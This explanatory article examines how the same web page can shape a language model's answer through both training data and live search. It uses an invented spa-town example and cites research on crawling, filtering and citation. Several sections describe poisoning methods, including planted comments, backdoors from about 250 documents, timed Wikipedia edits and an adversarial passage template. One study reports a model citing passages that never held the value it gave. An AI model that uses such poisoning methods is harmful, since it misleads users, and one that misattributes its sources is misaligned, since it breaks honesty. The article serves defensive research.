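# Shared web sources in language-model training and live search

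## How a web page can reach an answer twice

Large language models learn most of what they can state about the world from training text that their developers collected, much of it from the web. Many models can now also search the web while they work on an answer. A web page can therefore reach an answer through training, months or years earlier, or through search, just before the model writes. Some pages reach it both ways. What the model learned in training then agrees with what it finds in search, which looks like confirmation by a second source even though both came from the same page.

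Journalists and intelligence analysts know the same trap as circular reporting. One report reaches an editor by two channels and passes for two reports.

### Training, snapshots and memory

Training starts with pretraining, the largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. Each wrong prediction leads to small changes in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The finished model's memory is what it can state with no document in its prompt. This memory comes only from those changes, because the model has no copy of the collection to consult. Researchers also call the weights parameters and the memory parametric knowledge.

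Developers get much of the collection from crawlers, programs that download a page and then follow its links to download more. The best-known public supplier is Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has collected pages since 2008 and publishes a new crawl about once a month, free to download. Each release is a crawl snapshot, a dated copy of the pages collected. The October 2026 snapshot holds 2.16 billion pages, by Common Crawl's count. Common Crawl describes it as a sample of the web, with some new addresses and some that earlier crawls had visited. Developers filter the pages before training on them. Filtered Common Crawl data made up more than 80% of the training text for GPT-3, the model OpenAI described in 2020. A 2024 Mozilla Foundation study found that at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 had trained on such data.

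A snapshot does not change once Common Crawl has released it. If someone corrects a page the week after the crawler's visit, the snapshot keeps the old text, and a model trained on the snapshot learns it. Every model also has a training cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. A page that first went online after the cutoff cannot have shaped the model's memory.

### Search and retrieval

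Search engines also crawl the web, but they keep their copies current. These copies form a search index, the collection of pages from which a search system picks its results. Google may revisit a news homepage every few minutes but wait a month to revisit a page that has not changed in years.

The usual way to connect such an index to a language model is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The term goes back to Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, who joined a trained model's parametric memory to what they called a non-parametric one, an index of Wikipedia that the model could consult. Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026), in *DenialRAG*, write the procedure as a formula:

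$$a = G(q, R_k(q, K))$$

Here $q$ is the user's question and $K$ is the collection of documents. The retriever $R$ picks the $k$ passages from $K$ that best match $q$, and the language model $G$ produces the answer $a$ from $q$ and those passages. When a fact changes, it is enough to update $K$ without retraining $G$.

The formula has no separate symbol for the model's memory, which is part of $G$, so it is easy to overlook that $G$ and $K$ may share sources. If a page in $K$ was also in the training collection, its text can enter the calculation twice, once directly as a passage and once through the model's weights.

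OpenAI's and Google's documents allow the same page to be used in both training and live search. OpenAI runs one crawler called GPTBot, for pages that may go into training, and another called OAI-SearchBot, for pages that may appear in ChatGPT's search results. A site owner can allow one and block the other. If a site allows both, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both purposes to avoid fetching pages twice. Google also reserves the right to use crawled data more than once, and the *Changelog* for its crawling documentation describes one infrastructure that serves Search, Gemini (its family of language models) and other products. Site owners can use a setting named Google-Extended to keep their pages out of Gemini's training while staying in Google Search. Search Engine Journal reports from Google's documentation that the setting also covers "grounding", which means giving the model text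 from the search index when it receives a prompt. An owner who doesn't use the setting therefore leaves both routes open. These documents cover only what is permitted and don't show how many pages are actually used both ways.

### The Ellsmoor bathhouse

In an invented example, the small spa town of Ellsmoor has a bathhouse that opened in 1887. Hardly anyone outside the town has written about it. The owner of the hotel next door wants to advertise the oldest bathhouse in the region, so they publish a local history page that gives the opening year as 1787.

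In April a crawler follows a link from a hotel directory to a hotel's page, downloads the page and adds it to that month's snapshot. A developer uses the snapshot to train a new model. The page passes the developer's filters, and the model learns to connect the Ellsmoor bathhouse with 1787. A single page may leave no usable trace in a model, but this example supposes that this one did. Meanwhile the hotel's page stays online, and a search engine indexes it. The following year a user asks the model when the bathhouse opened. The model would have answered 1787 from memory alone, but its search tool also returns the hotel's page, which gives the same year. The model answers 1787 and adds a link.

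The user gets one date and one link, and can't tell whether the date came from the model's memory or from the page. The link is weaker evidence of the date's origin than it looks. In an experiment in *Cited but Unused* (2026), researchers changed the relevant value in every retrieved passage, so that an answer with the original value had to come from the model's memory. The model (Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small one) sometimes gave the original value anyway and attached a citation. In 35 such cases, the cited passage never contained the value. The researchers also tested an automatic checker that scores how well a passage supports a claim. It distinguished claims from memory from claims based on the passages barely better than chance, scoring 0.532 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On average, it gave the claims from memory higher support scores. At Ellsmoor, unlike in the experiment,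 the memory and the page have the same date, so even a perfect checker would find no mismatch and would approve the link.

### Poisoning by either route

The hotel owner wanted to impress guests and probably never thought about language models, but some people do. A planted page is a page, or text added to someone else's page, that a person puts online so that models will repeat its claim. Security researchers call this practice poisoning, a term that covers two rather different tasks.

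Poisoning the training route means getting text into the collection from which a future model learns. The attacker cannot choose which pages a crawler will visit or which will survive filtering, and so has to work in bulk. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) examines public comment sections as a way to do this, and estimates that a comment has about a 0.13% chance per page of ending up in the training data. Earlier work had found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. Graf and colleagues calculate that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages to get that many in, which is feasible with automated commenting. Teaching a model a false belief, such as a wrong date for a bathhouse, could take more or fewer pages than planting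 a backdoor. Graf and colleagues also trained small models on text with planted comparisons between two rival companies. The models' preferences shifted clearly toward the favoured name, although later training removed much of the shift in the larger models.

Poisoning the search route means placing text where a search tool will find it. This leaves the model's weights unchanged, and a single document can be enough. In Zhurekbay and colleagues' study, the attacker may add one passage of at most 100 words and knows only the question, the right answer and the wrong answer to be promoted. The passage mentions the right answer and gives a reason to dismiss it. For Ellsmoor, it might read: "Many guides give 1887, but that was the year the bathhouse was rebuilt. It opened in 1787." Success varied widely between models, and each of the five defences tested still let some attacks through. On the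 open web, the passage must also outrank competing pages. This is easiest in a data void, a question on which few reliable pages exist, such as the history of the Ellsmoor bathhouse.

Language-model training and live search both draw on text from public web pages. Someone who plants a page for live search to find therefore also makes it available to training crawlers, with no extra effort.

### Memory as a check on search

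An attack that works only through search can fail because the model may have already learned the correct information in training. Several defences use this by having the model write down what it learned before it relies on the retrieved pages, and then compare the two.

*ASTUTE RAG* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) collected ten Google results for each of about a thousand questions. Roughly 70% of the passages did not directly contain the right answer. For 19.2% of the questions, the answer Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave from memory conflicted with the retrieved one. Memory was right in 47.4% of those conflicts and the retrieved text in the rest, so a system that always used the search results would have rejected a correct answer in nearly half of them.

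Wang and colleagues have the model write a passage from memory, or none if it has no reliable information. The model then adds this passage to the retrieved ones with a label for its origin, groups the passages that agree, and chooses the answer with the best support. Wang and colleagues describe the memory as a "consensus" from the training data and expect "mutual confirmation" between it and the retrieved pages. In *TrustRAG*, Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025) use the idea to defend against deliberate attacks, and hold that the model's knowledge can "even rebut malicious documents".

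Checking a model's memory against a retrieved page assumes that the two are independent, meaning that an error in the memory does not make the same error in the page more likely. When this holds, two matching answers are better evidence than either alone, because independent sources seldom contain the same error.

This defence fails in the Ellsmoor case. The model writes from memory that the bathhouse opened in 1787, the search tool returns the hotel's page with the same date, and the comparison groups the two as mutually confirming. The false date then looks better supported than it would have without the defence. The comparison can catch an error that came through training or search alone, but not one that came through both.

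The conflict figures cannot show how often memory and search share an error, because they come only from cases where the two disagreed. Tests of poisoning have a similar gap. Zhou and colleagues assume an attacker who adds documents to the retrieval database but leaves the model's training alone, so the model's memory in their tests does not contain the planted claim. Yet their examples of real-world attacks are edits to Wikipedia and fake news articles, both of which training crawlers can also collect.

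For a page newer than the training cutoff the assumption is on much firmer ground. Had the hotel owner put the page up after the model's cutoff, the memory would have held 1887 or nothing, and a comparison would have either exposed the conflict or had nothing to add. (Unless, that is, the owner took the date from an older page that the model had already learned from.)

### Same page, copied claim, separate reporting

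Two matching answers can count as one piece of evidence or two, depending on where the claim came from, and there are three cases to distinguish.

Sometimes the same page is on both routes, as with the hotel's. If the town council's page has the correct year and travels both ways, the model answers correctly, but the answer still rests on one source. Retrieving a page that the model has already trained on can still help. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, trained models of up to 3 billion parameters, small by current standards, and gave the larger ones a search store filled either with pages from their own training data or with pages they had never seen. The familiar pages brought 72–92% of the improvement that the new ones did. Models evidently retain so little of a typical page that seeing it again helps, so system builders have no strong reason to keep old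 pages out of the search store. Retrieving the page makes its content easier to use, but no more likely to be true.

A claim can also reach an answer through two different pages. Suppose a travel blogger repeats the date from the hotel's page, and the snapshot includes the blog but not the hotel's page. The model learns 1787 from the blog, and the search tool later returns the hotel's page. The pages have unrelated addresses and, if the blogger wrote in another language, different wording. But the model's memory and the retrieved text both originate with the hotel owner, so treating them as independent evidence counts the same source twice, just as it would with one page.

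The defences rely on sources that reported a fact separately. For example, a local historian might take the year 1887 from the council's minutes, while a journalist takes it from a newspaper that covered the opening. The model learned from the historian's page, and the search tool finds the journalist's article. Their agreement is some evidence that the year is right, because a mistake by the historian would not have led the journalist to make the same one. However, independence is a matter of degree. If the 1887 newspaper had copied its date from the minutes, both pages would still trace back to the minutes.

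A program that compares web addresses cannot distinguish the blogger's copy from the journalist's independent report, because each is a different page with a matching date. Page-level overlap is the share of pages in one collection whose exact address is also in the other, so it misses both. Claim-level overlap, the share of claims in one collection that also appear on any page in the other, counts both but doesn't show which one was copied. Even a matching address doesn't show where a model learned the date, since a model whose training data included the hotel's page may have learned it from the blog.

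## From web page to training data and model memory

Before the hotel's page at Ellsmoor can affect a model's memory, a crawler has to find and fetch it, the developer's software has to keep its text, and the model has to learn the date from that text. Most pages drop out before training begins. The early steps are best documented for Common Crawl, but Graf and colleagues point out that the AI companies' own crawlers may visit different sites, return more or less often, and send pages through different filters.

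### Which addresses Common Crawl visits

Common Crawl keeps a database of addresses and picks each month's visits from it. The crawler finds new addresses in links and in sitemaps, the lists of pages that site owners publish for crawlers. Sebastian Nagel, a Common Crawl engineer, described how addresses are picked in a reply to Thrush (2022), *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project*. Each address has a score that starts from a ranking of the page and rises slightly with each day since the last visit. Pages that the crawler has never visited get a larger bonus. The score falls with each day since the crawler last saw a link to the page, and falls further if the page was missing or unchanged at the last visit. The software skips addresses with low scores, then takes each site's pages in order of score until it reaches a limit for that site. Common Crawl removes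 an address from the database if the crawler has not come across it for 13 months.

How many of a site's addresses the database holds depends on the site's harmonic centrality, a measure of how few links separate it from the rest of the web:

$$H(x) = \sum_{y \neq x} \frac{1}{d(y,x)}$$

Here $d(y,x)$ is the number of links on the shortest path from site $y$ to site $x$. A site that links to $x$ directly adds 1 to the sum, a site two links away adds a half, and a site with no path to $x$ adds nothing. Suppose the hotel's only link comes from a directory to which 1,000 other sites link. The hotel gets 1 from the directory and 500 from those sites, plus smaller amounts from sites further away. If its only link came from a blog that no site links to, the hotel would get only 1.

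This favours well-linked sites but still includes others. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts (a host is one site name, such as www.example.com), or about 53 pages per host. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sorted the domains in that month's crawl into six tiers by PageRank, a related score in which a link from a well-linked site counts for more. The two lowest tiers held 99% of the domains and 70.5% of the pages with enough text to analyse. Their sites included those of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a German hair salon, so a small-town hotel's site could also be among them.

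Small sites make up most of Common Crawl, but many others are missing from it. In October 2026, Lawenda drew 10,000 domains at random from the Slovak registry (*Who sets the consent signal?*, 2026). Of these, 7,787 answered a request, but Common Crawl had recorded only 2,254 of the 10,000 from July to September. For Germany, the number of recorded domains was 13.4% of the number registered.

Once the crawler has reached a site, it usually fetches most of the pages it knows there, but the exceptions include some of the best sources. In *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, Ostendorff (2026) studied 5.7 million hosts in an early-2024 snapshot and found almost no correlation (−0.08) between how much of a host the crawler had fetched and how many of the fetched pages passed a filter for useful training text. Ostendorff estimates that Common Crawl knew the addresses of tens of millions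 of pages good enough to pass the filter but had not fetched them, and that many of these were from news publishers and scholarly archives. Common Crawl notes that highly ranked domains tend to be underrepresented because the crawler obeys site owners' restrictions and limits its load on their servers. The crawler could easily fetch all twelve pages of the hotel's site and miss the one article about the bathhouse in a regional newspaper's archive.

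### Pages that return and pages that don't

Of the 2.14 billion pages in the August 2026 snapshot, 0.7 billion had addresses that Common Crawl had never visited. The other two thirds were repeat visits.

Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026), in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, worked out what this repetition looks like over years. They model the web as an urn of addresses. Each crawl draws a share $c$ of the urn, and between crawls a share $\alpha$ of the addresses survives while new ones replace the rest. If all addresses behaved alike, the share of one crawl that turns up again $\Delta t$ crawls later would be

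$$g(\Delta t) = c\,\alpha^{\Delta t}$$

which shrinks towards zero. The same two numbers also predict the discovery curve, a running count of the different addresses found over a series of crawls. Paris and colleagues fitted both formulas to Common Crawl's data for 2020–2025, counting domains, and got conflicting values. Returning domains weigh most in the overlap between crawls, and newcomers weigh most in the discovery curve, so a conflict means that the domains do not all behave alike. Adding a permanent core $\kappa$, which every crawl includes, removed most of the conflict:

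$$g(\Delta t) = \kappa + (1-\kappa)\,c_s\,\alpha_s^{\Delta t}$$

Here $c_s$ and $\alpha_s$ apply only to the domains outside the core. The estimate of $\kappa$ is about 0.4 from both kinds of data, so about 40% of the domains the crawler can reach appear consistently from crawl to crawl, and the rest appear intermittently.

A domain can be in the core even if some of its pages are not. Paris and colleagues counted page addresses in a separate, twice-yearly crawl of German academic sites, and $\kappa$ was only 0.06. One reason pages drop out is that Common Crawl's crawler visits a page less and less often if it rarely changes (Common Crawl, 2026). The hotel's history page, which nobody edits, might therefore appear in one snapshot and then be absent for months. A model may have trained on the page even if it is missing from the latest snapshot. A developer who combines several snapshots is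 more likely to catch such a page, but also collects frequently visited pages several times.

### Sites that keep the crawler out

Site owners can use a robots.txt file to tell each crawler which pages it may fetch, but compliance is voluntary. Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the lines that block its crawler, CCBot.

Reliable publishers use such blocks far more often than unreliable ones do. In *Is Misinformation More Open?*, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) compared 3,369 news sites that Media Bias/Fact Check rates as reputable with 710 that it rates as sources of misinformation. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable sites barred at least one AI crawler completely, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. Between 40% and 50% of the reputable sites restricted CCBot, compared with fewer than 5% of the misinformation sites. The gap is recent,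 since only 23% of the reputable sites had barred any AI crawler in September 2023.

Ordinary websites seldom opt out of AI training. Lawenda found an opt-out on 0.70% to 3.82% of reachable sites in five Central European countries, and many of those came from a web platform's default settings rather than a decision by the site's owner. These figures are somewhat too low because Lawenda took the sites from Common Crawl's records, which leave out sites that block its crawler, CCBot. In Slovakia, the records missed about a third of the opt-outs.

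So newspapers are disappearing from new snapshots faster than the sites whose errors they correct, and someone who plants a page for models to learn from has no reason to block crawlers. The loss is smaller for live search, because a newspaper that blocks CCBot but allows search crawlers can still supply the right date when a user asks, even to a model that never trained on its article.

### From saved page to training text

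Common Crawl saves the HTML that a server sends but does not run the page's JavaScript. Many sites use JavaScript to load text after the page opens, and that text never enters a snapshot. The effect is clearest in advertising. Graf and colleagues found more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 saved pages but no text advertisements, and 92.9% of the slots were empty placeholders. Running the JavaScript made little difference. When they reloaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, most advertisements appeared in frames whose text the page itself cannot access, and the few with readable text contained nothing that an advertiser had written. A false claim is therefore much more likely to be captured if it appears in an ordinary paragraph than in an advertisement.

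Comments are usually in the HTML, and Graf and colleagues used them to measure how much is lost at each later step. They took 181,857 pages from a December 2025 snapshot and found comments on 3.4% of them. To avoid posting on live sites, they replaced the comments in their saved copies with their own texts, each a question and answer totaling about 37 words. They then ran the copies through the software used to build Dolma 3, the openly documented training collection for the Olmo 3 models.

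The software first extracts each page's text, removing menus, code and other surrounding elements. This step kept 71.9% of the inserted comments. A deduplication step, which removes repeated documents, had no effect on the comments that remained. This makes sense because it compares whole documents, and two different articles with the same comment are still different documents.

Filtering removed far more. A set of rules rejected pages from blocklisted addresses, pages of unsuitable length, and pages with too many symbols or repetitions, and 28.8% of the pages passed. Of those, 40.4% passed a language filter, which required a probability above 0.65 that the page was in English and at least two common English words. Of the remaining pages, 47.1% passed a quality classifier, which scored each page against a threshold for its topic. Multiplying the three rates shows that 5.5% of the pages passed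 all the filters.

The inserted comments caused few of these losses, since pages with their original comments passed the filters at a similar rate, 7.2%. The language filter wouldn't remove an English page like the hotel's. If English pages do about as well as others under the remaining rules, its chance of surviving would be closer to one in seven. A page's presence in Common Crawl, which anyone can look up, is therefore a poor guide to its presence in a model's training data.

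None of these filters checks whether a page is true. The quality classifiers score text by how closely it resembles good training material, but their standards for that differ. Ostendorff ran ten of them on the same pages. One, from the DCLM project, gave non-English sites a median score of 0.29 and English sites 0.0005, while another scored the English sites higher. So one developer may keep a page that another discards.

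### Comments compared with Wikipedia

Graf and colleagues combine the steps into one probability, that a comment on a randomly chosen crawled page ends up in the training collection:

$$P(\text{included}) = P(\text{page has comments}) \times P(\text{extracted}) \times P(\text{passes filters})$$

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

Each factor after the first applies only to what passed the previous step. Multiplied together, the factors give the 0.13% stated earlier. Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, so planted text in comment sections could in principle reach about twice as many documents as Wikipedia contributes.

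This comparison makes comments look more powerful than they are. Reaching the 0.13% would require someone to reach every page with a comment section, and many sites screen comments in ways that aren't visible in a saved page. A comment also adds only a few dozen words to someone else's page, whereas a Wikipedia document consists entirely of Wikipedia text. Developers often give Wikipedia extra weight, too. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, put its share at 4.3% of the training data for an earlier OLMo model, many times its share of Dolma 3's documents. The 0.13% estimate still shows that the filters do not keep planted comments out, at least in the one pipeline that Graf and colleagues tested.

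Developers generally train on the complete copies of Wikipedia that it publishes on a schedule, because it forbids crawlers from scraping the live site. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found that the copying software went through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace. They could predict when it would reach a given article, usually to within half an hour, so an attacker could insert false text just before the article was copied. Volunteers reverse most vandalism quickly, but about 32% of reversals took more than an hour. From 18 months of edit records, and without making any edits, the researchers estimated that well-timed changes could have put false text into 6.5% of the articles in an English snapshot. They warned Wikipedia and proposed copying the articles in random order or holding back recent edits until trusted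 editors had time to reverse the bad ones.

Volunteers would soon have corrected an edit like that in the live article, which is what a search tool finds, but a model trained on the snapshot might have learned the false version. Comparing the model's memory with search results would then reveal the error, which it would not do for the hotel's date.

### Rewriting by other models

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text in cleaner prose before another model trains on it. To test how this affects planted text, Graf and colleagues took 300 documents that had passed the filters and contained a planted claim that one company was better than another. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the documents paragraph by paragraph in the style of Wikipedia, and the claim survived in 65.3% of them.

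Text that depended on exact characters survived rewriting much less often. The trigger for one kind of backdoor survived in only 6.7% of documents, and strings of random characters survived in 1.2%. Rewriting is therefore a fairly good defence against backdoors but a poor one against false statements in normal sentences, because a faithful paraphrase keeps the page's errors. For example, if a page wrongly says "The bathhouse opened in 1787", the rewritten version could begin "Founded in 1787, the bathhouse" and repeat the wrong date.

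Much rewriting now happens before a crawler collects the page. Visokay and colleagues estimate that, after correcting for detection errors, about 24% of crawlable pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text by August 2026, up from close to zero before 2022. The share was 27.5% among pages on the least-linked sites and 11.6% on the best-linked. If a travel site has a chatbot summarise the hotel's page, the next snapshot will include the date in new words, and a search for matching sentences will not connect it to the hotel.

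### What models learned from planted text

A claim can be in the training collection without the model learning it. Graf and colleagues measured learning separately in their experiment with rival companies. They trained models of five sizes on web text from Dolma 3 and tested three pairs of companies, such as Citroën and Renault. For each pair, they wrote 60 short texts in favour of one company, trained on 40 and kept 20 for testing. The planted text made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens, the word fragments that a model processes.

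The test used pairs of sentences that were identical except that the company names were swapped, and recorded which version the model gave a higher probability. Models trained without planted text preferred the favoured company 52–55% of the time. Graf and colleagues repeated the test after instruction tuning, the later training on example conversations that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. This later training contained no planted text. The table gives the rise in preference, in percentage points, over an unpoisoned model of the same size at the same stage.

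| Model size (parameters) | Before tuning: 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | After tuning: 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

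Before tuning, even the lowest rate of planted text, 0.001%, moved the largest model's preference by 11.2 points. That model trained on roughly 52 billion tokens, so 0.001% still came to about 520,000 tokens. At around 50 tokens per text, this is some 10,000 copies drawn from just 40 originals. The smallest model trained on a twentieth as much text, so its data contained a twentieth as many copies at the same rate, which may be why its preference moved less.

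Tuning removed most of the effect, especially in the larger models. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the remaining shift was 2 to 3 points and no longer grew steadily with the amount of planted text. With only 20 test comparisons for each pair of companies, a shift that small could be noise. The texts in the table imitated a chat between a user and an assistant. Graf and colleagues also planted the comparisons at the highest rate without chat labels, which is closer to how a hotel's page would read. In that test, the tuned 1.3-billion-parameter model showed no shift towards the favoured company.

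Zhang and colleagues had found a more lasting effect. They trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them planted. The planted text included product preferences and false facts, such as the claim that California is larger than Texas. After tuning, the models still leaned towards the planted answers. The two studies used different chat formats and tuning data, either of which might explain why the effect lasted only in Zhang's. But 0.1% of 100 billion tokens is 100 million tokens, far more than a hotel owner could write.

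### Why 250 documents can plant a backdoor but not necessarily a belief

As few as 250 documents can plant a backdoor, a very small number compared with these quantities. In *Poisoning attacks on LLMs require a near-constant number of poison samples*, Souly and colleagues (2025) found that this number holds regardless of the size of the model or its training collection.

A model learns a backdoor more easily than a fact. A backdoor connects a rare trigger, such as a meaningless string of letters, to one fixed behaviour. Ordinary text does not contain the trigger, so it does not contradict the connection, and adding more of it does not dilute the backdoor much. A fact has no trigger, so the model has to produce it in answer to differently worded questions from people who have never seen the planted text, and the model may have learned the opposite from other pages.

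Zhang and colleagues tested both kinds of attack. Their most effective backdoor used a trigger to make the model answer in gibberish. It worked on up to 100% of prompts and survived tuning even when the planted text was only 0.001% of the total. Without the trigger, the model's answers were indistinguishable from a clean model's. The planted beliefs shifted the models' preferences but did not reverse every answer, and Zhang and colleagues tested them only at the 0.1% rate. So the 250-document result does not show how many web pages it takes to plant a false belief in a model.

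For an obscure subject, the number may be fairly low. If hardly any pages give the bathhouse's true opening year, little in the training data contradicts 1787. A false claim about the length of the Nile would be contradicted by thousands of correct pages.

### How many times a model has to meet a fact

*From Data to Knowledge* (2025) argues that there may be no clear point at which a model has learned a fact, and instead measures how recall improves with the number of times the model encounters it.

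Invented facts give the cleanest measurement because a model cannot have learned them elsewhere. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) describes 360-million-parameter models pretrained on such facts, each repeated a controlled number of times. Their accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose steeply over the first 300 or so exposures and levelled off at around 1,000. Multiple choice is a lenient test, since picking the right date from a list is easier than stating it without options.

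A model trained on real text can learn rare facts and forget common ones. *LMEnt* (2025) followed a model of about a billion parameters through its training and tested it every 20,000 steps. The model learned 8% of the facts that appeared in only one to ten documents. It recalled frequent facts better overall, but it forgot 5.2% of those that appeared in more than a thousand documents. The test counted a fact as learned if the model answered at least one question about it correctly, so some of the 8% may be lucky guesses.

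How well a model learns a fact depends on how the exposures are worded as well as how many there are. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports on already pretrained models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, some of which learned each fact from one repeated statement and others from varied examples. The models trained on one repeated statement often gave answers that were only approximately right, and they scored 26–28 percentage points higher under lenient marking than under strict marking. Those trained on varied examples had higher strict scores on questions that required them to apply a fact or combine it with others.

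Deduplication can remove identical copies of the hotel's page, but it leaves paraphrases, which models learn from more effectively. If a dozen travel sites restate the date in their own words, the model trains on a dozen different wordings of a date the hotel's owner made up. Twelve is well short of 300, but the 300 figure comes from a model hundreds of times smaller than those people now use with search, and larger models may need fewer.

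## From web page to search results and the prompt

Through live search, the hotel's history page can affect an answer even if only one copy exists, as long as a search system finds it, ranks it high and puts its text in the prompt. A crawler still has to fetch the page first, as it does for training. The remaining steps happen in the seconds after a user asks a question, and outsiders see little of them because AI companies don't publish their indexes or ranking rules.

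Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, observed some of these steps. From 24 June to 21 September 2026, they sent 651 questions about US home internet providers to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity every day, and collected 143,249 answers with their links. A second set of 55 questions, about software for architecture and construction firms, added 14,850 answers. Links show only the end of the process, so they also replayed the 651 questions 13 times through the companies' programming interfaces. ChatGPT's interface returns the model's search queries and a ranked list of the pages found. Gemini's returns no ranked list, and there was no replay for Perplexity, so the most detailed results are about ChatGPT. The replays used small, cheap models (GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite), and larger models may search differently.

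### From a question to a list of pages

The model first decides whether to search. In the three-month collection, 30.8% of ChatGPT's answers had no citation. Most of the questions it answered without searching in the replay also had uncited answers in the collection, which suggests that many of the uncited answers came from memory alone.

When it does search, ChatGPT rewrites the question as about four short queries, which keep only 43% of the question's words. It adds the current year to about 23% of the queries, and 28% include a brand that the user did not mention. It often searches again for companies it found in the first round. Gemini writes about three full sub-questions that are closer to the user's wording, and it adds a brand to only 5% of them. Both models write new queries each time a question is asked. Between two runs on the same day, ChatGPT's queries overlapped by 2.7% and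 its cited pages by 15%, so two people who ask about the Ellsmoor bathhouse on the same afternoon may get answers based on different pages.

The search system then merges the results into one ranked list. A page's rank correlated weakly with how close its meaning was to the queries (0.20) and even more weakly with how many words it shared with them (0.08). Most of the ranking comes from signals that Chen and Koudas could not see.

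The ranking also differs from those of the public search engines. For the same queries, 97% of the pages that ChatGPT retrieved were missing from Google's top 50 and 99% from Bing's top 30. Even Gemini, which uses Google Search, mostly cited pages outside Google's top 50. However, about half of ChatGPT's pages came from websites that had another page in Google's top 50. So a person can't find out what ChatGPT read about the bathhouse by typing the question into Google.

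These figures don't show whose index ChatGPT uses. Microsoft says that its service for supplying web text to models "powers nearly every major AI assistant in the market". PPC Land's *Microsoft explains why Bing's AI index is nothing like traditional search* (2026) reports that the company treats choosing text to support an AI answer as a different task from ranking pages for people. ChatGPT could therefore have received a page from Microsoft even if that page is missing from Bing's public results.

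### From the list to the citations

For each question, ChatGPT consulted 26 pages on average and cited 3. All 22,315 addresses it cited in the replay appeared in its own search results. It cited 43.8% of the pages at the top of a results list, 12.2% of those at ranks 6 to 10, and 3.5% of those at ranks 11 to 20. A page that came back from several searches had 10.8 times the odds of being cited. At equal rank, ChatGPT cited companies' own pages more often and seldom cited lists, comparisons or Reddit threads.

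A high rank helps a source partly because its text comes earlier in the prompt. In a controlled experiment, Chen and Koudas gave the models eight real sources for each of 100 questions and rotated the sources through all eight positions. ChatGPT's model cited the same source in 60% of answers when that source came first and in 43% when it came last. Gemini's model cited it 57–59% of the time in every position.

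The wording of a page affects whether the search system retrieves it. Chen and Koudas compared pages on the same website so that the site's popularity would not distort the result. Pages with a title or paragraph close to users' questions got more citations, and a title one standard deviation closer was associated with 14.1% more. Features that marketing consultants recommend, such as FAQ sections, made no reliable difference. All the page features together explained only 2.8% of the variation in ChatGPT's citations between pages of the same site, while how often the search system returned a page and how high it ranked it explained 32%. A hotel owner could improve a page's chances of being cited by titling it "When did the Ellsmoor bathhouse open?", but couldn't predict its rank.

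The model also receives the 23 or so uncited pages, and readers can't tell whether those pages influenced the answer. If the hotel's page is among them and the model cites only a tourist board's page, someone who checks only the visible link will miss the hotel's page.

### How memory helps choose the evidence

Chen and Koudas also asked each model, with search turned off, which brands and websites it would recommend for every question, and compared these answers from memory with its searches. ChatGPT included a brand in its queries in 67% of cases when it had named that brand from memory for the same question, and in 11% of cases otherwise. Websites it had named from memory ranked 1.38 times higher in its lists and had 1.60 times the odds of being cited at equal rank. Of all its citations, 47% went to websites it had named from memory. When Chen and Koudas compared the citations with the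 websites it had named for a different question, the share was still 25%, so roughly half of the overlap may reflect sites that the model names for almost any question.

The model writes its first queries before it has read any search results, so a brand in them that the user did not mention can come only from its weights. What the model learned in training therefore influences which evidence is later used to check that knowledge. This links training and live search even when they share no page.

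Suppose the model learned 1787 from a travel blog. A user asks when the bathhouse opened, and the model searches for "Ellsmoor bathhouse 1787 history". That query fits the hotel's page better than the town council's page, which says 1887. The search system returns the hotel's page, whose date matches the one the model remembered and searched for. This could happen even if the owner put the page online after the model's training cutoff, too late for the model to have learned from it. Chen and Koudas measured brands, and it is an open question whether models add remembered dates to their queries as readily.

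An early mistake can affect more steps in a longer search. A model may use its first results to write the next queries, and Microsoft warns in a post quoted by Search Engine Journal that errors in early steps "compound through subsequent reasoning steps".

Memory also affects how the model uses the pages it retrieves. In 46% of cases where ChatGPT named a brand that was not in the question, none of the pages it cited mentioned that brand. In another controlled experiment, the models ranked products from fixed descriptions, and the prompt stated that the brand names were assigned at random and carried no information. Changing only the brand name still affected how often the same description reached ChatGPT's top three, from 80% of answers under one name to 39% under another.

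The findings on searching are weaker evidence of cause because they are associations. Well-known brands are also larger and have more pages describing them, which alone could bring them into the search results. Chen and Koudas offer the chain from memory to query to citation as a hypothesis, and say that testing it would require changing a model's memory and observing its searches. Their questions were all commercial, in English and about the US market.

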